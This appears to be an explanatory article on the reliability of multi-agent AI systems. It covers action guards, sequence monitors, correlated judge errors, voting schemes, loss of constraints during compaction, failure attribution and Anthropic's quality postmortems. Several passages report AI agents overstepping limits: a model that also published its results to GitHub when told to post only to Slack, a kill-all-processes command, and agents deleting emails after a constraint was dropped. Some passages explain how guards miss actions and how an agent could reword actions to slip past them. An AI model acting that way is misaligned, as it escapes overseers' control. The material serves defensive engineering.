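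When the guard blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

Subagents need an extra check because the orchestrator's brief takes the place of the user's message inside a subagent, so everything in the brief looks authorised. The guard therefore reviews the brief before the subagent starts, while the user's real request is still visible. It also reviews each action the subagent takes and its final report.

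Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios about running software systems. Many of the missed actions were file edits that never reached the guard. Ambiguous requests are the hardest cases, so the 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, but the result suggests that letting project edits skip the guard is riskier than it looks.

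### Comparison with users who approve nearly everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's equivalent guard approves 99% of the actions it reviews.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers also refused less often as they saw more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful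 than ordinary users, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the safety system may flag different kinds of sessions in each mode.

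Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the guard with synthetic cases. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the guard more context, such as whether a repository is public, which helped cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. A test of planted instructions shows less about the guard's contribution, because attacks rarely succeeded even without auto mode. Against three Claude models, 0.09% of attacks succeeded without auto mode and none succeeded with it.

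People may still be useful reviewers of larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

Codex combines a sandbox with a model-based check. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews only the actions that need to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, Codex found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

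The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, close to the 89% that Claude Code's guard caught in the experiment with testers. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show which guard is better.

This arrangement takes little compute, but the sandbox determines which actions it reviews. If old-reports is inside the folder that Codex may change, the deletion can run without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that the feature should complement good sandbox design and monitoring, not replace them.

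### Monitoring the whole sequence

Checking one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over a task. Suppose orders above €5,000 need a manager's approval, and a purchasing agent places three orders of €4,000 with the same supplier. Each order is within the limit, but together they come to €12,000 that no manager has approved.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company added a monitor for whole sequences of actions. During internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods did unwanted things that existing tests hadn't anticipated. In one case, it was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but also published them on GitHub. OpenAI paused access to the model while it worked on new tests, further training and the monitor.

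The monitor checks the run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

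These results are encouraging but hard to assess, because OpenAI gave no detection rate or false alarm rate, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The severity ratings are also debatable. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out before running.

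A sequence monitor may also react too late to prevent the first harmful steps. The purchasing agent's first order could have reached the supplier before the pattern became visible. *AIRGuard* (2026) combines the two approaches by checking each new action and keeping a record of earlier ones. A guard with that record could stop the second €4,000 order before it goes out.

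## How errors combine when the parts work together

Suppose the purchasing agent takes ten steps to place the chair order and makes two tool calls in each step. It gets each step right 95% of the time, and a guard wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable calls. The order depends on all ten steps and all twenty calls, so it is less reliable than either rate suggests.

### Ten steps and twenty checks

If the agent gets each of the ten steps right 95% of the time, the steps fail independently, and nothing corrects a mistake, all ten succeed 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of the time. The guard checks each order 20 times and wrongly objects in 0.5% of checks, so it interrupts 1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5% of harmless orders. If an interrupted order counts as a failure, only 54% of orders go through correctly. For all ten steps to succeed 95% of the time, the agent would have to get each one right about 99.5% of the time.

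The 60% estimate is too low if some mistakes don't matter. In the scaling study of agent teams, an error rate 17.2 times as high came with only 1.2 times as many failures. The estimate is also too low when mistakes cluster in difficult tasks, as they tend to. If the agent makes no mistakes on the easy half of the orders and gets 90% of steps right on the other half, it still averages 95% per step, but 67% of orders succeed instead of 60%.

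A second guard makes interruptions more frequent. If either guard can block a call, each has a 0.5% false positive rate, and their mistakes are independent, they interrupt 18% of harmless orders.

### Two checks that miss the same things

The reason to add a second guard is that it may catch what the first one misses. If the guards miss shares *a* and *b* of prohibited actions, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss an action is

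*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

If two guards each miss 10% of harmful content, both miss 1% of it when their misses are uncorrelated (*r* = 0) and 5.5% when *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 0.5, the second guard catches 45% of what the first one misses, instead of 90%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two guards miss the same actions, using 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a guard should have blocked. Two Claude judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing one of the judges with a set of 174 fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

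The rules match patterns in a command's text, while the judges interpret the command, so it makes sense that they would fail on different actions. But Yang couldn't establish that their errors were independent, and developers had tuned the rules on some of the test cases. On a separate set of cloud and infrastructure actions, the rules missed 53%. Also, nobody in these tests was trying to evade the guards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write commands that none of them matched.

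Correlation limits panels of evaluators in the same way. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, their votes are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. As the panel grows, this approaches 1/*r*, so with a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand judges are worth only about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine votes worth 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people, and the sample included many items on which people disagreed,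 so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions with definite answers. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Using different models helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.24 between different judges, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training. Its ten judges were still equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining models improved the reliability of code by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors were independent.

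### Correcting mistakes at each step

A system can reduce the drop in success over ten steps by catching mistakes before the next step builds on them. Suppose an evaluator catches 80% of wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and gives the agent one more try with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and all ten succeed 89% of the time. If the same evaluator checks only the finished order and the agent starts again after a rejection, the success rate is 79%. Checking only at the end also repeats more work, about three steps per order on average, compared with 0.4 when the evaluator checks every step. But checking every step takes at least ten evaluator calls.

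Voting can correct a step without a separate evaluator. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system called MAKER that samples answers to one step until some answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right one is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

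For the chair order, with *p* = 95%, this gives:

| Required lead (*k*) | One step right | All ten steps right | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 95% | 60% | 10 |
| 2 | 99.7% | 97.3% | 22 |
| 3 | 99.985% | 99.9% | 33 |

The lead needs to grow only slowly as the task gets longer. At the same 95%, a lead of six would give a 98% chance of completing a million steps without an error.

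Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The model was wrong about once in 1,000 moves, so it would almost certainly have failed without voting. When an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake.

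MAKER also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The researchers found that these faults were signs of confused reasoning, and that discarding the answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

Few jobs meet the conditions that made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each move was tiny and had one right answer in a fixed format, so software could count matching votes. Two good comparisons of office-chair suppliers would never match word for word. Above all, the right answer has to be more likely than any particular wrong one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that when some wrong answer is more likely, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose the model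 gets one of the ten steps right 45% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Requiring a lead of three votes then produces the right answer 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten produces it only 12% of the time.

Voting can fail when a model keeps making the same mistake, as it did in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave o4-mini the strategy and had it make one move per call. With 11 pieces on each side, which takes 143 moves, voting raised the success rate from 14% to 76%. With 12 pieces and 168 moves, the success rate with voting was only 16%. Most moves were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, and it kept making the same mistake. When votes disagreed, LEAD had the model work out the next eight moves instead of one, which could reveal that a move led to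 trouble. This raised the success rate with 12 pieces to 56%. Pushkin and Abbé's voting baseline didn't discard suspicious answers as MAKER does, but discarding them would help only if the wrong answers looked suspicious.

### Faults that belong to no single part

Some failures occur even though each part does what its developers intended. Suppose the guard blocks a search for disputes involving one of the chair suppliers because a complaint in the records contains a threat. The search tool returns an empty list, the subagent reports that it found no disputes, and the main model recommends the supplier. The error arises because the tool returns the same empty list whether a search was blocked or found nothing. Fable 5 creates a similar risk by returning a success code for blocked requests. Developers can prevent this by having every tool and subagent return a separate status for blocked,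 failed and empty results, and passing that status to the main model and the evaluator.

A verdict can also fail to prevent harm if no part of the system acts on it. In Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 answered "review" instead of "block" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. If a person handles those cases, GPT-5.5 misses only 1.4% of dangerous actions. If there is no reviewer and the harness stops only actions marked "block", it misses 9.8%. Yang found that changing how "review" verdicts are handled was enough alone to reverse five of the study's conclusions.

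An evaluator can work against a guard. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to split an order so that each part stays below the approval limit, and the agent correctly refuses. If the evaluator's rubric checks only whether the order is complete, the evaluator fails the refusal and sends it back. The agent refuses again, and the loop continues until the budget runs out. It is worse if the agent gives in and tries different ways of splitting the order. If a guard has an independent 10% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of five attempts gets through 41% of the time. The rubric should therefore accept a justified refusal as a finished result, and the harness should limit repeated attempts, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

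Compaction can remove a restriction that both the agent and the guard depend on. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The summary leaves out that sentence and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails. A guard that read the same summary would have no basis for blocking the deletions.

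The harm seems to come from losing the user's restrictions, rather than from summarising itself. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared agents given the full history, a summary that included the restrictions, and a summary that omitted them. Agents never violated the restrictions in the first two conditions, but did so 87% of the time in the third. The researchers used four areas of work that had already produced many violations, so the rate is probably lower in ordinary use.

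Ordinary benchmarks can hide this fault. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forcing models with million-token windows to compact their context early barely changed their task scores. But in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. Many of those instructions existed only in the conversation, so the agent couldn't recover them from the project's files. One remedy is to keep such instructions outside the text being summarised, which *Governance Decay* (2026) calls constraint pinning. The guard should receive the same pinned instructions.

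### Before, beside or after the main model

A guard on a text answer can run before the main model starts, while it writes, or after it finishes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, estimated the delays by replaying recorded answers. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, roughly one sentence each, and the guard took 36 milliseconds per check. The table applies these figures to a model that writes 40 tokens per second, and assumes that checking a prompt also takes 36 milliseconds:

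| Position of the guard | First sentence appears | Answer is complete | What the user can see before a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, checking only the prompt | 0.29 s | 4.04 s | The whole answer |
| Beside, with each sentence held until it passes | 0.29 s | 4.04 s | Nothing |
| Between sentences, with the model waiting | 0.29 s | 4.58 s | Nothing |
| After, with the answer held back | 4.04 s | 4.04 s | Nothing |
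| After, with the answer already on screen | 0.25 s | 4.00 s | The whole answer |

Running the guard beside the model looks best here because the model takes 250 milliseconds to write the next sentence, far longer than the check takes. The advantage shrinks with a faster model. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a sentence in 31 milliseconds, the guard can't keep up, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. A guard's speed therefore matters mainly relative to the main model's speed, as *Predict, Don't React* (2026) also argues.

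Checking an answer while the model writes it can also save computation. Stopping unsafe answers early saved between 64 and 451 tokens per answer, depending on the benchmark. SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences. But each sentence checked is another chance for a false alarm, and SentGuard flagged 7.4% of safe test answers at some point. A prompt check is still useful because it can stop a plainly prohibited request before the main model starts answering.

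A guard that runs at the same time as the main model costs money even when it causes no delay. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) measured no added delay for three guards during 200-token answers, but the guards used a second GPU. Building the guard into the main model avoids a separate call but may still slow the model down. *ADTGuard* (2026) checks every token and adds about 2.3 milliseconds to each, which would come to 0.37 seconds over 160 tokens. *PGuard* (2026) attributes much of its built-in guard's delay to how the guard processes the prompt. The main model reads many tokens at once, but a simple version of the guard updates its score one token at a time, so the hardware has to launch many small operations. A guard that adds 1% to the computation can therefore add more than 1% to the waiting time.

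An action guard usually has to finish before the action runs, because the agent may not be able to take back an order it has sent. The harness can prepare the order during the check, but must hold the final call until the guard has finished. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds for a guard that writes a single word, and about 60 milliseconds for the slowest tenth of calls, excluding network delays. Twenty of these checks would add about half a second to the chair order. A guard that reasoned for three seconds each time would add a minute. If the operator needs an explanation, the guard can write its verdict first, as in *Protect* (2025), where the software acts on the verdict while the guard is still writing its reasons.

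Some rules don't need a live check. Koch and Wellbrock leave rules such as fair supplier ranking to audits, and they warn that too many live checks can lower the success rate without making the system much more trustworthy.

### Tuning the system as a whole

Teams usually improve one part at a time, using that part's own score, which can be a poor guide to its value in the system. When Yang added a pack of cloud-security rules, the fixed rules missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, did catch a few that the judges missed.

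Adjusting every part according to the result of the whole task would be better, but it is difficult. Developers train a neural network by calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the error. They can't do that calculation across a whole system that includes tool calls, ordinary code and written messages between models. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) surveys the alternatives, which include having a language model suggest changes to the prompts or to the arrangement of the parts.

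Running the whole system to test each change also takes a lot of computation. *Optimas* (2025) reduces the number of runs by training a separate reward function for each part, which estimates how much that part's output contributes to the final result. It then improves each part with a suitable method, such as rewriting a prompt, choosing another model or training the model's weights. The paper applies this approach to five systems. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains one model both to do a task and to write the summaries it uses in later steps. Training rewards both according to whether the task succeeds, so the model can learn which details the later steps will need.

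Joint tuning improves only what the final reward measures. If the reward counts finished features but not broken restrictions, training does little to make the model keep "don't touch the billing folder" in a summary. If a guard's block counts only as a failed task, the agent may learn to word its actions so that the guard lets them through. The reward should therefore subtract points for actions the user didn't authorise, including those the guard missed, and give credit for correct refusals. The labels for those cases have to come from a source other than the guard, or the system will learn to exploit the guard's mistakes.

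## Finding which part failed

When a purchasing system produces a wrong order, the trace of the run shows where the mistake became visible, but the mistake may have begun much earlier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause". Suppose a subagent misreads an expired contract as valid. The main model recommends that supplier, the evaluator passes the draft because the sum is right, and a guard finally blocks the order because the supplier isn't approved. The only error message comes from the guard, the one part that caught the problem.

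Running the order again may not help, because the subagent may read the date correctly the second time. Sometimes no part has broken its specification, as when the guard blocked the supplier search and the tool returned an empty list. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) therefore argues that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system.

### MAST, a list of 14 failures

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, lists ways that teams of agents fail. Cemri and colleagues published it in 2025, after six experts studied traces from seven agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. The experts compared their labels and refined the definitions over several rounds, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. A language-model judge made it possible to label far more traces, and the collection now has 1,642.

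| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
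| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The evaluator that checked the sum but not the contract would be labeled as checking too little. The label describes a failure, but it doesn't show that a better check would have saved the order. The experts whose agreement the kappa measures had worked out the definitions together, so a new team might agree less often. The judge can also make mistakes.

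Failures in later systems fit the three groups better than they fit the individual modes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined three failures among agents that estimated probabilities. In the first, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, which is a breakdown between agents. In the second, later stages of a pipeline accepted weak evidence from earlier ones, which is a verification failure. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint, which matched no single mode.

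*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep their own private context. The MAST categories for repeated steps, lost history and conversation resets assume a shared process, so they don't apply to these agents. Other failures among them, such as "undiscovered capability", have no MAST equivalent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sensibly advises teams to build their first list of failures from their own traces.

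### Naming the agent and the step

To repair a particular run, a team needs to find the step that made it fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call this task "failure attribution". They define an error as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failed run into a success. If several errors qualify, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

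The Who&When dataset has 184 failures from 127 systems. Software generated most of these systems, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The rest of the failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents whose logs have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, nearly half an hour on each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

The labels are judgements based on reading logs, not on rerunning the tasks with the errors corrected. The definition also assumes that everything after the correction goes right. If the agent misreads the contract at step 3 and forgets the delivery charge at step 6, step 3 is the decisive error, but a team that fixes only step 3 will still get a wrong order.

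Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the error: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log identified the responsible agent with 53.5% accuracy but the faulty step with only 8.7%. Going step by step gave 32.1% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. The paper's headline results take the agent figure from the first method and the step figure from the second.

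Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, because a team has only a few agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the Magentic-One logs and the right step in 6.9%, so it often named the right agent but the wrong step. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, step accuracy fell to almost zero on the longest logs.

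Simple rules can do as well as a judge. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a program that looks for error messages, repetition and drift from the task. On the Magentic-One logs, the program and a GPT-4o judge each found the right step 17.2% of the time, and the program named the right agent more often. On the short logs, the judge was clearly better, at 30.2% to the program's 12.7%.

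Accuracy has since risen a lot. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a model first turns the log into a graph. Each node summarises what an agent did, and links show where a later step reused something faulty from an earlier one. A second model starts at a suspicious node and works backwards, moving the blame to an earlier step only if the original log supports it. In the chair order example, it might trace the wrong recommendation back to the misread contract.

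The table gives results obtained without access to the right answer. A2P prompts the model to reason about what would have happened if a step had been different, and CHIEF builds a graph with a fixed structure.

| Method | Model | Step, short logs | Agent, short logs | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log (2025) | GPT-4o | 13.5% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 53.4% |
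| Whole log (2026) | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| A2P | GPT-4o | 47.5% | 65.4% | 29.3% | 58.6% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6% | 68.8% | 29.3% | 72.4% |
| Adaptive graph | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

The previous best step accuracy on short logs was 51.6%, so the new method leads by about four logs. On Magentic-One, three methods tie for the highest score, 17 of 58 failures. Bakish and colleagues also report that the graph method came within three steps of the error in 84% of short logs, but that range spans seven steps, which is most of a log with at most 10.

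Better organised logs helped weaker models most. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the short logs rose from 20.6% to 48.4%, while Opus 5's rose from 46.4% to 48.8%. Supplying the right answer didn't consistently help, although FAMAS, which had it, reached 41.4% on Magentic-One.

These tools are more useful for finding which agent fails most often than for explaining a single failure. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A judge biased toward naming that agent would give the same answer, so a team should check a sample of the verdicts by hand.

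### Runs that finish but fail

*When Agents Fail*, from October 2026, distinguishes success from valid completion. A run completes validly if it ends normally and leaves something the benchmark's grader can use, even if the answer is wrong. For example, a purchasing agent that saves a readable draft for the wrong supplier has completed validly but failed. If the agent instead saves the right draft and then crashes, it may succeed without completing validly.

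The study crossed four models with four harnesses and ran each task four times. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several days, Kimi K2.7 gave these results:

| Harness | Valid completion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100.0% | 12.0 |
| Pi CLI | 99.3% | 11.9 |
| OpenCode | 88.0% | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53.3% | 58.7 |

A team that monitored only crashes would have chosen Codex CLI. The problem was pairing Kimi with Codex CLI, since Qwen3.6 scored 61.2 in Codex CLI and Kimi did well in OpenCode.

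The main cause of the gap remains unknown. In the traces, the researchers found that Kimi sometimes reasoned about what it would do next, then returned neither a tool call nor any text. This happened in 40.5% of runs in Pi CLI and 6.75% in Codex CLI, and never in the other two harnesses. These missing actions can't explain most of the gap, because within each harness the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others.

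MiniMax M3 had the opposite problem in Codex CLI on AgentSkillOS, where agents choose skills and deliver files. It scored 36.4 overall but about 95 on the runs that completed validly, which were just over a third of the total. Those runs may have been easier, but the developer should look first at why the agent didn't finish the others or deliver their files.

### Anthropic's degraded answers in 2025

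Live products rarely have a grader for each answer, so a fault can spread before anyone measures it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse:

| Fault | Start | Models affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from September 4 |
| A wrong setting corrupted text generation | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back September 2 |
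| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of tokens | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back from September 4 |

The misrouted requests went to servers set up for a forthcoming context window of a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change sent more requests there, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users active in this period had at least one misrouted message. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a bad experience while others noticed nothing. OpenAI's router failure at GPT-5's launch had also made a model look worse than it was.

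The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third appeared in August, when engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for software that sometimes dropped the most probable token. They had fixed what they believed was the root cause, but the workaround had also been hiding another bug. That bug could appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools.

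Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Even if every misrouted answer had been useless, a fault in 0.8% of requests would have lowered the average score by less than one point. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users noticed the problem first, in early August, but their reports looked like ordinary complaints until they became more frequent. Reports jumped on August 29, but engineers didn't connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

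Anthropic attributes the problems to "infrastructure bugs alone", and none of the three bugs involved a new or retrained model. But two of them changed which tokens came out, so a customer who called the same model through Anthropic's API, with the same prompts and harness, could have received worse answers.

### Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained, this time about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes:

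| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 – April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 – April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt instruction to write less | April 16 – 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The evaluations had partly detected the first problem. They showed slightly worse results at medium effort, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for shorter waits. Users disagreed with that choice, and the company restored the higher setting.

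The second change should have deleted old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Because of a bug, it did so on every later turn, and Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The same kind of loss hurt GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments, one of which hid the bug in most command-line sessions, also made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related repositories to review, it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

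The third change limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. They used a wider set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Such a drop is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it four times out of five takes about 2,900 tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

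Anthropic says that its API and the layer that runs the models were unaffected. Willison (2026) concludes from this that the harness was at fault, not the models. The length limit shipped on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched to the new model also got a new prompt. The line-by-line test separates the two effects, because the limit hurt both Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Both post-mortems are Anthropic's own accounts, and outsiders can't check the server records behind them.

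### Isolating one part

A useful trace must include each part's inputs as well as its outputs. Who&When's logs contain only the agents' outputs, and Bakish and colleagues expect that adding inputs would make diagnosis easier. For the chair order, the trace should include the vendor record, any summary that replaced it, and every guard verdict. An engineer can then see whether the prompt lacked the contract date or the model failed to use it.

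To test a suspected cause, the engineer can restore the state just before the error, replace one part and rerun the rest, using a simulated supplier so that no real order goes out. If the system gets 12 of 40 reruns right with the current summary prompt and 34 of 40 with the previous one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the results were 12 and 15, chance could easily explain the difference.

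If two parts changed at the same time, the engineer should test all four combinations. These invented success rates show why:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 90% | 92% |
| New prompt | 89% | 75% |

The full table shows that the new prompt and the new model are each nearly harmless alone, but together they lower performance by about 16 points more than their separate effects would predict. Restoring either the old prompt or the old model in the failing system, which scores 75%, therefore recovers most of the loss and makes whichever part was restored appear to be at fault.

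Deliberate fault injection starts from a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks. Its developers inserted a controlled error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed. This gives more reliable labels than reading logs. AgenTracer, a small model for diagnosing failures, was trained partly on data made this way, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026).

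A team can do the same with its own system, for instance by changing a contract date in a database reply and checking whether the evaluator detects the change. The team should also rerun the task without the fault, because some runs would have failed anyway. The method covers only faults that someone thought of, and few people would think to test a session an hour after its user left.

Each trace should record the versions of the model, prompts, router, guards and evaluators, settings such as reasoning effort, and any experiment running at the time. If the 2025 traces had identified the server group for each answer, engineers could have compared complaints between groups. The record also has to show where a fix is live. On September 12, 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status page, reported no ongoing issues, but the routing fix reached the last of the company's own servers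 on September 16 and Amazon's service by September 18.

Evaluators need version records because a new judge can make an unchanged system look worse. If the pass rate falls on the day the judge changes, the team can have the new judge grade last week's answers. If those answers pass less often than they did under the old judge, the change of judge accounts for at least part of the drop.

Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, test every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model, and have more of its staff use the same build as the public. It will also gradually roll out changes that might make Claude less capable, which leaves some users without the change for comparison.
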